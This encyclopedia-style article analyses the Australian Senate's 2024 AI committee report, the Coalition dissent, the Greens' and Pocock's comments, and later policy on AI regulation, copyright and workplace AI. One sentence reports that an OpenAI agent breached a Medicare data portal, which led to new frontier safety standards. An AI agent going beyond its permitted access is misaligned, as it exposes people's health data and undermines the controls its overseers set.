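# The Coalition dissent and the Greens and Pocock comments on the Australian Senate's 2024 artificial intelligence report

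## The committee, its report and the three minority statements

In November 2024 a committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, ended an eight-month inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) with 13 recommendations to the government. The first and largest was for a single, economy-wide law on uses of AI that carry a high risk of serious harm. Two senators from the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties that was and remains in opposition, dissented. The Australian Greens and the independent senator David Pocock attached comments in which they asked for more, or for the same things sooner, but did not dissent. Of the committee's six members, only the two from Labor, the governing party, added no separate statement.

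A Senate committee's recommendations do not bind the government. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal response on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report.

### Who sat on the committee

A select committee is a temporary committee that the Senate creates to investigate and report on one matter, whereas it appoints standing committees at the start of each Parliament, as Sheppard explains in *Is committee work overburdening senators*. Both kinds usually take written submissions, hear witnesses and report their findings to the chamber, according to the Australian Senate's *Committees*. The Senate also decides how many seats each party gets on a committee. Most committees reflect the make-up of the chamber, the Australian Senate's *Committee membership* notes. In 2024 Labor governed without a Senate majority.

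Tony Sheldon of Labor chaired the committee and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair; both represented New South Wales. Labor's other member was Lisa Darmanin of Victoria, who replaced Fatima Payman in mid-2024. James McGrath of Queensland and Linda Reynolds of Western Australia were the Coalition members. Pocock, who represents the Australian Capital Territory, was the sixth member. Varun Ghosh, another Labor senator, joined as a participating member, a status that ordinarily carries no vote.

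Two sources misstate Reynolds's party. One reposted PDF of the report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), wrongly lists her as Labor, which would give Labor three votes and imply that one of its senators opposed the committee's Labor chair. The Australian Senate's *Members* page lists her as a Liberal, and she signed McGrath and Reynolds' *Dissenting report* as a Liberal senator. The trade outlet Cyber Daily made a smaller error in *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024), placing both dissenters in the Liberal National Party, the merged Liberal and National organisation in Queensland. McGrath belongs to that party, but Reynolds does not.

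Labor had only two of the six votes, so Sheldon needed support from either the two Coalition senators or Shoebridge and Pocock. Judging by the minority statements, he almost certainly got it from Shoebridge and Pocock. Pocock backed every recommendation and Shoebridge did not dissent, which leaves four senators on one side and the two Coalition senators on the other. A report that had to satisfy a Greens deputy chair and an independent was likely to ask for more regulation than the Coalition wanted, and probably for less than the Greens would have proposed alone.

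### From a failed motion to a final report

The Coalition had first proposed a different committee. James McGrath moved for a Joint Select Committee on the Opportunities and Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence, with members from both houses of Parliament. David Pocock's *Voting Record* dates the vote to 18 March 2024 and lists him as abstaining. In a media release the same day, *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence* (2024), McGrath said Labor and the Greens had voted the motion down. He complained that the two parties were not open to an inquiry on something of this magnitude, and that their approach was to "stick their head in a bucket of sand".

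The complaint was soon out of date, because on 26 March, eight days after the vote, the Senate set up its own select committee on much the same subject. Labor and the Greens had rejected McGrath's version, but they evidently did not object to an inquiry as such. The new committee had a Labor chair and a Greens deputy chair.

The Coalition eventually got a joint committee, which both houses resolved to create on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a joint statement by the opposition frontbenchers Hastie and Duniam, discusses the government's support for the Coalition's proposal. This time the opposition also shared the chair. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), which covers the early advice the committee sent the prime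 minister in October, names the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair. The final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

The Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* sets out the 2024 committee's broad terms of reference, which included trends in generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound), bias and error, foreign approaches to regulation, the growth of a local AI industry, threats to democracy, and the technology's environmental impact. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of public hearings between May and September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney.

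The committee's original deadline was 19 September 2024. On 17 September the Senate extended it to 26 November so that members could see whether generative AI affected the United States election of 5 November. On 10 October the committee tabled an interim report on AI and democracy, with five recommendations about elections. The 222-page final report followed on 26 November, in Parliament's last sitting week of the year and, as Pocock pointed out, possibly of the parliamentary term. That left very little time to pass any bill the senators wanted before the next election.

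### High-risk AI, guardrails and the three legal options

In January 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which leads federal policy on AI, conceded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". McGrath and Reynolds quote this twice against the government. In September 2024 the department published a voluntary safety standard for organisations that build or use AI, and a proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Consultation on the paper closed in early October, so the committee reported while ministers were still deciding what to do.

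Mandatory guardrails are binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI systems. The proposals paper listed ten. Among other things, an organisation would have to manage risks throughout a system's life, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards, and keep a human able to intervene. It would have to tell people when AI is making decisions about them, give them a way to challenge the result, keep records, and show through a formal assessment that it complied. The voluntary standard recommended nearly the same measures.

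These duties would attach only to high-risk AI, meaning uses likely enough to cause serious harm that special rules should apply. Systems that rank job applicants or help to diagnose patients are natural candidates, unlike spam filters. The line is hard to draw in law, and there are two basic ways to do it. A principles-based definition sets a test to apply to each case. The test in the proposals paper was based on how severe and widespread the harm could be, for instance to people's rights, health, safety or legal position. A list-based definition names the uses that count, which gives businesses more certainty but becomes outdated as the technology changes. A test can adapt to those changes, but it leaves people arguing over how it applies to them.

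The committee asked for both, a test supplemented by a non-exhaustive list. It wanted the list to specifically include AI that affects the rights of people at work and general-purpose AI models, which it defined as systems with a wide range of possible uses, "both intended and unintended by the developers". Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the main example. General-purpose models are an odd entry on a list of uses, because a model is not a use. Listing them would treat them as high-risk whatever a particular customer did with them.

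Defining the duties and the systems they cover still leaves open which law should contain them. The proposals paper offered three options:

- **Option 1, amend existing laws.** Parliament would write the guardrails into statutes that it already has, and the regulators that enforce those statutes would enforce the guardrails too. The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body that McGrath and Reynolds cite, named the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law as frameworks that could be adapted in this way.
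- **Option 2, pass a framework law.** One new act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, for everybody. Parliament would then amend the existing statutes to apply those common definitions, and enforcement would stay with the existing regulators.
- **Option 3, pass one AI act.** A single new law would contain the definitions and the duties, apply them across the whole economy and bring its own system of enforcement, potentially under a new regulator.

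Under the first two options, a guardrail applies only where an existing statute can give it legal force, whereas an AI act can impose duties in areas that no current regulator covers. The committee chose Option 3, the AI act. The Coalition senators wanted to amend existing laws first and use an AI act for any gaps that remained.

### The dissent and the additional comments

Senate committee members who disagree with all or part of their committee's report can attach a dissenting report. Members who do not formally dissent but want to add something, or to press a point harder than their colleagues would, attach additional comments instead. The title therefore shows a senator's attitude to the report as a whole but is a poor guide to their view of any single recommendation. Senators also sometimes mix the two terms. When McGrath and Reynolds dissented from the interim report in October, their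 *Dissenting report* referred to their own "additional comments".

McGrath and Reynolds signed the November dissent as "the Coalition members of the committee". They respond to each of the 13 recommendations, then to the interim report's proposals on elections. The last of these proposals appears under the heading "Recommendation 14", although the final report has no recommendation with that number. They make no numbered recommendations of their own. The table below sets their answers beside the recommendations, which are shortened from the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024). Robodebt, mentioned in the twelfth recommendation, was an automated government scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients and led to a royal commission.

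| No. | What the committee recommended | Coalition senators' stance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AI act for high-risk uses (Option 3) | Not necessarily opposed; last resort only |
| 2 | Define high-risk AI by principles plus a non-exhaustive list | Robust principles would be enough |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on that list | No list needed if the principles are robust |
| 4 | Increase support for Australia's own AI capability | Agree that it is important; no explicit verdict |
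| 5 | Count AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Oppose |
| 6 | Apply work health and safety law to AI risks | Support, for legitimate health and safety risks only |
| 7 | Consult workers and employers on further regulation | Support |
| 8 | Keep consulting creative workers on the taking of their work | Oppose copyright breaches; no explicit verdict |
| 9 | Make developers disclose, license and pay for copyrighted training data | Call for openness; no explicit verdict |
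| 10 | Consult urgently on paying creators for AI outputs based on their work | Support |
| 11 | Adopt the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions | Final position withheld |
| 12 | Adopt the Robodebt royal commission's legal framework and monitoring body | Consistency with guardrails; no explicit verdict |
| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Support |

In their dissent, the Coalition senators oppose only one of the report's 13 recommendations outright. They support three, and a fourth on a condition. Their views on the other eight are less clear. On copyright, for example, McGrath and Reynolds criticise the technology companies in terms close to the committee's own and call on developers to be open about their training data, but they do not say whether the law should require them to. The text supports reading their position either as agreement or as a way of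 avoiding a commitment.

In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), Pocock supports all 13 recommendations but thinks that some should go "further, faster". He adds four of his own. He wants the government to give priority to a bill for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period, ban AI in electoral material before the next federal election, and fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He also calls for an urgent bill to strengthen copyright law, along with money for a copyright register and enforcement.

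Shoebridge signed the Australian Greens' comments. He expressly endorsed only the committee's recommendations on automated decisions, so his support for the rest is inferred from his not dissenting. His main regret was that the committee had concentrated on high-risk AI and proposed no overall strategy. The Greens added four recommendations. The first was consultation on a national AI strategy. The second was guidance to stop companies from using contracts in the creative industries to unfairly acquire a person's likeness or work for AI. The third was that software should make decisions without human intervention only where the people concerned end up better off. The fourth was a plan for the environmental effects of AI, including building standards for data centres and benchmarks for their energy and water use.

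## Deciding whether to pass a single AI act, and how soon

McGrath and Reynolds began their reply to the committee's first recommendation by conceding that they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI act, but they thought Parliament should use one only as a "last resort".

To support this, McGrath and Reynolds cited submissions to the inquiry from three organisations. The Financial Services Council, which represents financial firms, did not want red tape to burden the AI industry unduly, particularly where sector rules already dealt with the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia wanted the government to review how well existing statutes could regulate AI. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), an association of technology companies whose members include Google and Meta, asked the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing frameworks before it enacted any law specific to AI.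 The senators concluded that an AI act should cover only gaps that Parliament could not close by amending existing laws. They also argued that an act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when Australia's productivity growth was already close to stagnant, so Parliament should consider one only if "absolutely necessary".

The three citations are weaker support than their number suggests. The senators took them all from a single page of the committee's report, and two of the organisations represent businesses that an AI act would bind. Citing DIGI is also awkward, because the same dissent attacks Google and Meta for evasive answers about their training data. Better support appears one paragraph later in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia* (2024), the second chapter of the committee's report. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner,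 told the committee that discrimination law already covers new technology. She wanted the government to adapt such laws where appropriate and then identify any gaps that needed specific regulation. That is almost exactly the Coalition's position, and she has no commercial stake, but McGrath and Reynolds did not cite her.

The Coalition senators gave no evidence for their productivity claim. An AI act would impose some compliance costs, but it might also increase the use of AI by making people trust it more. The government had argued in 2023 that low public trust was one reason for Australia's low adoption rates. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, later agreed with the Coalition on the order of work. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it recommended using existing laws first and technology-specific regulation "only as a last resort". It thought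 AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty. However, it warned only about "poorly designed regulation", which is a weaker claim than saying that any AI act would do harm.

### The committee's answer

The committee relied partly on gaps that the government had identified in its September 2024 proposals paper. Legislators wrote many existing laws on the assumption that humans act and make decisions, so it is unclear when a developer or deployer is responsible for what an AI system does. People harmed by a system may be unable to learn how it works, which makes it hard to seek redress. The remedies available to them are also uncertain.

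These gaps in the laws as they stood do not quite refute the Coalition's position, because its test was which gaps would remain after Parliament had amended those laws. An amendment could, for example, specify who is liable when software makes a decision.

The committee had a better argument about the process of amendment. If Parliament reforms one area of law at a time, it will put some areas first, and rights in the others may "fall through the cracks". The same technology could also end up under inconsistent rules. Because AI changes quickly, Parliament might have to keep amending many statutes instead of one act. Option 2, the framework law, would address much of this concern while leaving enforcement to existing regulators. The committee saw merit in it. McGrath and Reynolds did not mention it, although it would seem to suit them.

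The committee conceded that an AI act might duplicate existing rules and asked the government to minimise the overlap. It also pointed out that an act would not prevent targeted amendments, which it expected Parliament to need in areas such as workplace and electoral law. Its least convincing argument was that an act would match the approaches of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the committee's own account, only the EU had a comprehensive AI law in force. Canada's bill was still before its parliament, and the US executive order on AI did not create an enforcement scheme like the EU's. The UK was relying on existing regulators, though its new government had promised a bill.

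Both sides therefore expected Parliament to amend existing laws, and both could accept an AI act. They differed over the burden of proof, because the Coalition would have required supporters of an act to show that the amendments had left gaps that an act should fill.

### Calling inaction a "disgrace" while urging restraint

Elsewhere in the dissent, McGrath and Reynolds sound much less patient. They call the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy a "disgrace" and say AI poses an "unprecedented risk" to cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions.

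The senators were wrong to charge the government with complete inaction. The proposals paper they discuss was itself AI policymaking, and in August 2024 the government had amended the Criminal Code to clarify that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover material made with AI. They had a stronger case in complaining that the government had no general, binding rules for AI ten months after admitting that existing laws were inadequate.

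The Coalition senators may have wanted quick action on particular threats through existing laws, but caution about new duties for business in general, which would reconcile their alarm with their restraint. Near the end of the dissent, they ask the government to minimise costs for businesses that do not develop or use high-risk AI, and in the same sentence insist that it must act on the risks to security and institutions. They also seem to have accepted some guardrails, since they wanted the government's own decision-making software to be consistent with them.

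But the senators did not name any amendments they wanted to the Privacy Act, the Corporations Act or consumer law. They also did not say how long Parliament should spend on amendments before turning to an AI act, or how it would know that amendments had failed. Without a time limit or a way to judge failure, a government can put off a last resort indefinitely. In its 2026 response, the Australian Government noted that the Coalition "did not provide any alternate recommendations".

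### Whether good principles make a list redundant

Recommendations 2 and 3 concerned which AI uses the act would cover. The committee preferred to combine principles with a list of high-risk uses. McGrath and Reynolds argued that sufficiently robust principles would already capture every high-risk use, making a list redundant. They also complained that the committee had not explained its preference in much detail. That was fair, as its explanation was one paragraph on the weaknesses of using either method alone. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, both supported combining the two.

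The redundancy argument leaves out the value of certainty. If diagnostic software is on the list, a hospital can know that the duties apply without paying for legal advice or waiting for a court to interpret the principles. This ought to appeal to senators who worry about compliance costs. But a business that did not find its product on the list still could not be sure it was exempt, because the list would be non-exhaustive.

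A list would also cover general-purpose models, which the principles might miss because a test based on severity of harm might not capture a model apart from its uses. The committee wanted to name these models because they have many possible uses and because their developers are secretive, hold market power, use copyrighted and personal data, and have a record of avoiding accountability. It cited Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in May 2024 gave OpenAI's GPT-4 49 points out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

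Several of these reasons are more complaints about companies than evidence that their models are dangerous, and copyright or competition law could address some of them. The range of uses is a stronger reason, because a fault in one model can affect every product that other companies build on it. When some developers objected to the cost of compliance, the committee replied that firms able to build such models could afford it. That is clearly true of Google and Amazon, but less so of a start-up or university that releases a small model. McGrath and Reynolds shared the committee's irritation with the large developers, but never said whether their robust principles would cover those companies' models.

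### The Greens' strategy and Pocock's timetable

In the Australian Greens' comments, Shoebridge objected that the focus on high-risk AI had left out many mainstream uses, "many of which are positive but none of which are without risk". The objection has some force, since small harms can add up across millions of users. But a risk-based law deliberately leaves low-risk uses alone, and Shoebridge did not say what rules he would apply to them.

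His proposed national strategy was meant to develop "sovereign capacity for human-centric AI", meaning AI that Australia could build and control. It would cover investment, innovation and the workforce, and would give priority to environmental goals. Most of this is industry policy, which would not by itself regulate the everyday uses that concerned him. He also wanted to align Australian regulation with that of other places, including Europe, but the EU's act largely does not regulate uses that it neither bans nor classes as high-risk.

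Pocock accepted the focus on high-risk AI but wanted a guardrails bill introduced in the next sitting period, in early 2025. That was ambitious, because ministers had not yet chosen between the three legal options or settled the definition of high-risk AI. But he was not necessarily asking them to pass the bill by then, and drafting it would have forced them to make those choices.

Pocock based his call for a national AI safety centre on evidence from Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, a policy advocacy group. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but Sadler told the committee that the centre's job of promoting AI adoption competed with safety. He wanted an institute like Britain's to study the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

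### From voluntary rules to a frontier regulator

In its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails without having introduced a bill for them, and chose to rely on existing laws. It would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise", according to the plan, as quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The plan gave the Greens something close to the national strategy they had asked for, though without the environmental priority.

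In its April 2026 response, the government covered the recommendations on an AI act, the definition of high-risk AI and general-purpose models in one general discussion of safety and regulation. It did not say whether it accepted any of the three, but said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The government also funded the safety centre Pocock had asked for, though later than he had wanted, providing $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, for an Australian AI Safety Institute. The institute's job is to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, and the government said the institute "will not be a regulator". At this point government policy was closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the committee's report.

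It soon changed, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a "clear, consistent, and mandatory" national standard for AI on 15 July 2026, as quoted in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* (2026). A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, and he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026). He also said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". The law firm Gadens, in *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026), saw a shift from sector-by-sector responses to a unified framework. That sounds like the committee's first recommendation, but Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) indicates a different emphasis, with significant requirements for the operators of large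 data centres and AI infrastructure.

The government went further after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. On 10 November, Albanese announced binding safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They will also have to carry out risk assessments and make continuing disclosures about their safety frameworks, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026). The regulator will be part of the planned standards legislation, according to the union federation ACTU's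 *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* (2026), so it does not yet exist in law.

These standards are much narrower than an AI act for all high-risk uses. Suppose a recruitment firm ranks job applicants with a modest model of its own. Under the committee's approach, the firm would probably have to test the system, tell applicants about it and let them challenge the result. The frontier standards would not apply, because the firm does not develop frontier models. If it bought the service from OpenAI, the standards would bind OpenAI but not the firm. However, they could cover dangerous behaviour during a model's development, before any customer has put it to a high-risk use.

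The government is addressing everyday harms separately. Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, distinguishes frontier risks from harms such as unsafe chatbots for children, intrusive surveillance of workers and unfair automated decisions. In July the government announced priorities for dealing with these harms, including privacy reform, consumer protections and a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

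The November announcement most resembles the third of the committee's first three recommendations, which would have put special duties on the developers of general-purpose models. McGrath and Reynolds had thought it unnecessary to list those models. Yet the announcement also fits their last-resort test fairly well, because a narrow law on frontier developers could fill a gap that would be hard to close through the Corporations Act or consumer law. McGrath and Reynolds had proposed trying amendments to existing laws first, but the government acted after a breach without trying to regulate frontier developers that way.

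### Where the parties stood by late 2026

The Coalition has become more willing to support new rules for AI developers. In July 2026 Opposition Leader Angus Taylor told the public broadcaster SBS that the Office of AI would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder adoption. In August the Coalition welcomed the new joint committee, which Hastie and Duniam said would examine whether existing laws were adequate. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes Duniam as the committee's deputy chair rather than co-chair.

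In October the joint committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, Xinhua reported. McGrath and Reynolds had proposed nothing so specific in 2024. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) covered an accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter.

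In its November report, the joint committee supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* (2026) reports that the joint committee also backed training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies. The Coalition therefore seems to support regulating frontier developers, but that does not commit it to an AI act for every high-risk use.

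The Greens wanted stronger powers than the government offered in July. Shoebridge complained to SBS that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door" in the prime minister's office. A regulator that can impose penalties would address that complaint, but not his earlier one about everyday uses of AI.

Pocock supported all of the 2024 committee's recommendations but wrote a 69-page dissent from the 2026 report. The dissent argued for stricter legal safeguards, according to *Pocock: Major parties put AI ahead of community* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. He said that the 2026 recommendations were silent or too weak on some issues of fundamental concern to the public. He also accused Labor and the Coalition of a "bipartisan approach" that put foreign AI companies ahead of Australians.

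## Setting rules for work, copyright, automated decisions and data centres

The committee also made recommendations about particular uses of AI, most of which the government could carry out with or without an AI act. Recommendation 5, on AI at work, was the only one the Coalition senators opposed outright.

### AI at work

Recommendation 5 asked the government to ensure that its definition of high-risk AI "clearly includes" AI that affects "the rights of people at work". The guardrails would then apply to such AI. In *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the fourth chapter of its report, the committee reasoned that employers have more bargaining power than their workers, who often lack information about how AI influences their working lives.

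The committee had proposed treating AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk. McGrath and Reynolds replied that they did not regard all uses of AI by "people at work" as high-risk, and objected to "blanket" regulation. But the committee had not proposed covering all AI that workers use. A solicitor who asks a chatbot to shorten an email affects nobody's rights at work, but software that chooses which solicitors to make redundant does affect their rights, even if they never use it themselves.

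On a narrower point, McGrath and Reynolds were right to worry that a broad category of high-risk workplace AI might dilute the rules for the most dangerous uses. The government's proposals paper had suggested that software for scanning CVs or evaluating performance could be high-risk, but that software for pre-filling payroll records from attendance data probably would not be. The committee found the payroll example "concerning" because a mistake could seriously harm an employee, and it warned against trying to "pick and choose" which workplace uses should carry duties. On that reasoning, almost any software that handles pay or hours could be high-risk, however small or easily corrected its likely errors. McGrath and Reynolds could have asked to limit the recommendation to AI that significantly affects workers' rights. Instead they rejected it altogether, leaving unclear whether they would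 treat automated hiring and firing as high-risk.

In early 2025 a House of Representatives committee proposed broader rules that would classify all AI systems used for employment purposes, from recruitment to termination, as high-risk and ban final decisions without human oversight, according to iTnews' *HR uses of AI may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*. The committee also found excessive surveillance and data collection by employers, Medianet (2025) reported.

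McGrath and Reynolds supported their case against red tape with forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and contribute up to $115 billion a year to the economy. Both forecasts match the testimony of Steven Worrall, a Microsoft vice-president, almost word for word. The senators did not mention in their text that the claim came from a company that sells AI.

The same chapter quotes the Productivity Commission's submission, which cited an estimate of up to $115 billion "by 2030", or 5% of GDP. The Commission did not call this an annual amount, but both figures probably describe extra annual output by 2030, because 5% of Australia's yearly output in the early 2020s was roughly $115 billion. The senators left out the date and the Commission's warning that a robust estimate is difficult to make. The Commission later forecast about 4.3% higher labour productivity over a decade, which suggests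 a somewhat smaller and slower gain.

The jobs figure appears to count new jobs without subtracting those that AI eliminates. Neither figure measures the cost of Recommendation 5, which would affect only part of the AI that businesses use.

### Keystroke monitoring and workplace safety

Recommendation 6 was to apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI. This law requires employers to identify and minimise risks and to consult workers about them. McGrath and Reynolds agreed, provided the risks were "legitimate". They thought some submitters had exaggerated, citing one who called keystroke and email monitoring "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights".

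That submitter was the Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents unions in Victoria. It had used those words about AI-driven workplace surveillance in general. The senators mentioned only keystroke and email monitoring, which were among the milder examples the council gave. It also listed cameras that track workers and the collection of data about their emotions.

If an insurer recorded its employees' keystrokes, used AI to rank them by output and warned those at the bottom, the Trades Hall Council would object to the monitoring itself as a violation of the employees' rights. It would also want safety law to recognise the risk to their mental health, since it linked surveillance to overwork, stress and burnout.

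The committee shared much of this concern and called such uses "invasive and dehumanising". Under its recommendations, the ranking software would probably count as high-risk, and the insurer would have to manage the stress it caused. But the committee did not propose banning keystroke monitoring. It left the question of new rights against excessive surveillance to the House inquiry.

McGrath and Reynolds would not apply safety law to the insurer merely because it recorded keystrokes. But if the rankings made employees ill, the senators' condition for applying it would be met, because the Work Health and Safety Act already defines health to include psychological health. Their disagreement with the unions is about intrusive monitoring that does not make anyone ill.

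The Coalition senators also supported Recommendation 7, on consulting workers and employers about further regulation. But they did not want the government to make a business consult employees about its use of AI, as long as it follows existing law. Safety law already requires some consultation, so the senators had accepted part of this duty by supporting Recommendation 6.

The government has not acted on Recommendation 5. When it dropped the mandatory guardrails, it also dropped the high-risk category that would have included workplace AI. In its April 2026 response, it pointed to a review of national model safety laws that was considering AI, and to continuing talks with unions and business. It also cited an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which found that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency based this finding on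 the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it is a poor guide to the effects of current systems.

In November 2026 the joint committee recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools, according to Dynamic Business. McGrath and Reynolds could have accepted that recommendation in 2024, because encouragement does not oblige employers to do anything.

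### Copyright

Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text and other material, much of which they copy from the internet without asking the owners. A Google representative admitted to the committee that the company trained its AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Amazon would not disclose its specific sources, and Meta said it had used too much data to know whether particular items were under copyright.

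The committee called this "unprecedented theft". It was especially scornful of a Google executive who had defended keeping the company's training data secret by citing the importance of protecting intellectual property. McGrath and Reynolds criticised the same three companies for their opacity, and Pocock complained of their "disdain" for governments. IF Magazine reported that Ormston, of the music royalty organisation APRA AMCOS, saw unanimous agreement among senators on the urgent need to address AI's impact on creators. The senators did agree that AI threatened creators, but they did not all commit to the same remedy.

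Recommendation 9 would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, and to license and pay for them. McGrath and Reynolds wanted developers to be "upfront" about such works, but did not say whether the law should compel this and did not mention licences or payment. In their reply to Recommendation 8 they opposed breaches of the Copyright Act, but a developer could argue that its training does not breach the act, particularly if it copies the works overseas. The committee wanted unlicensed use to be made unlawful if it was not already. The Coalition senators also supported Recommendation 10, which was only for consultation.

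Some witnesses thought Australian copyright law was already too strict. A copyright advisory group for schools and public vocational colleges said it impeded AI development, whereas developers in the United States could rely on a "fair use" defence. The Copyright Agency, which manages licences for authors and publishers, replied that developers could license plenty of material, and that more than 24 lawsuits against developers were in progress in the United States.

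The Australian Greens raised a problem that requiring companies to obtain licences would not solve, because some may already hold them. Suppose an actor recorded an audiobook in 2015 under a contract that let the publisher use the recording "for any purpose". The publisher might now interpret this as permission to train a model or clone the actor's voice, though neither side had that in mind when they signed. The guidance the Greens proposed could explain how existing law on unfair contract terms applies, but could not by itself cancel a clause. The government listed the proposal in its response but did not announce any measure on old contracts.

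Pocock's proposed bill would strengthen the prohibitions on copyright infringement and clarify how the Copyright Act applies to generative AI. In support of the bill, and of his calls for a copyright register and more enforcement, he attributed four proposals to creative organisations:

- a robust copyright framework, to the Australian Society of Authors
- a national education program, to the Copyright Agency
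- a register, to the Music Council of Australia
- higher penalties and more resources for law enforcement, to the Australian Recording Industry Association

Pocock gave no footnotes for these attributions, and the committee's chapter on the creative industries does not corroborate them. It quotes the authors' society on competition from cheap AI-generated books, the Copyright Agency on licensing, and the recording industry on consent, transparency and enforcement in general. It does not mention the Music Council. The attributions may be accurate, but they are weak evidence of what creators wanted.

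The register could work against creators. Copyright in Australia arises automatically, so creators do not have to register anything. A register could help developers find the people they need to pay, but if developers were allowed to use any unregistered work, creators would have to register to refuse. In a letter to the prime minister, published by the News Media Alliance (2026), rights holders objected to "burdensome registries" for this reason.

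### Permission and payment after 2024

In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. The Attorney-General's Department explained that the exception would have let developers train AI on Australian works for free and without permission. Two months later, in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Productivity Commission also advised against introducing one immediately and recommended waiting three years to see how matters developed.

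The government still had to decide how developers should obtain and pay for permission. By mid-2026 it was considering three models, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. With voluntary licences, creators can negotiate a price or refuse. With collective licences, an organisation negotiates for many creators at once. An "extended" collective scheme also covers creators who have not joined, though they can usually opt out. With a statutory licence, the law gives developers permission in return for payment, whether or not the creator agrees. Recommendation 9 would have put the compulsion on developers rather than creators.

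In July 2026 Albanese promised that no company should train AI on Australian works without "the artist's control", including control over the price. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, quoted this promise to him in a November letter objecting to statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas. The earlier letter published by the News Media Alliance had objected to reported plans to protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or made a set number of deals. The signatories of both letters have a financial interest in keeping their bargaining power, and the government had not released a bill for them to assess. Still, it is hard to see how a statutory licence could give artists the control Albanese promised.

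APRA AMCOS argued against the companies in its submission to the joint committee, saying that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The government can also use this to argue that voluntary licensing is not working. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, has said there will be "a stalemate" without government leadership.

In its November report, the joint committee recommended paying creators whose work trains AI and penalising companies that do not comply, according to Dynamic Business. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the music industry remained opposed to any change in the law. But the music organisation APRA AMCOS, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, welcomed the report's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

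The Coalition has therefore gone beyond its 2024 dissent by supporting payment, though creators also want the right to refuse. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a major law firm is exploring a class action, so a court might have to decide whether past training was lawful. The government has also consulted on a small claims forum for copyright disputes, which would meet part of Pocock's request for better enforcement.

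### Automated decisions

Recommendations 11 and 12 concerned automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely make decisions about people. Recommendation 12 drew on the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that began under a Coalition government in 2015.

Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The system spread their annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. They then appeared to have hidden income while receiving benefits, and officials expected them to disprove the resulting debt. This use of averaging was unlawful, and automation let the government repeat the error on a huge scale.

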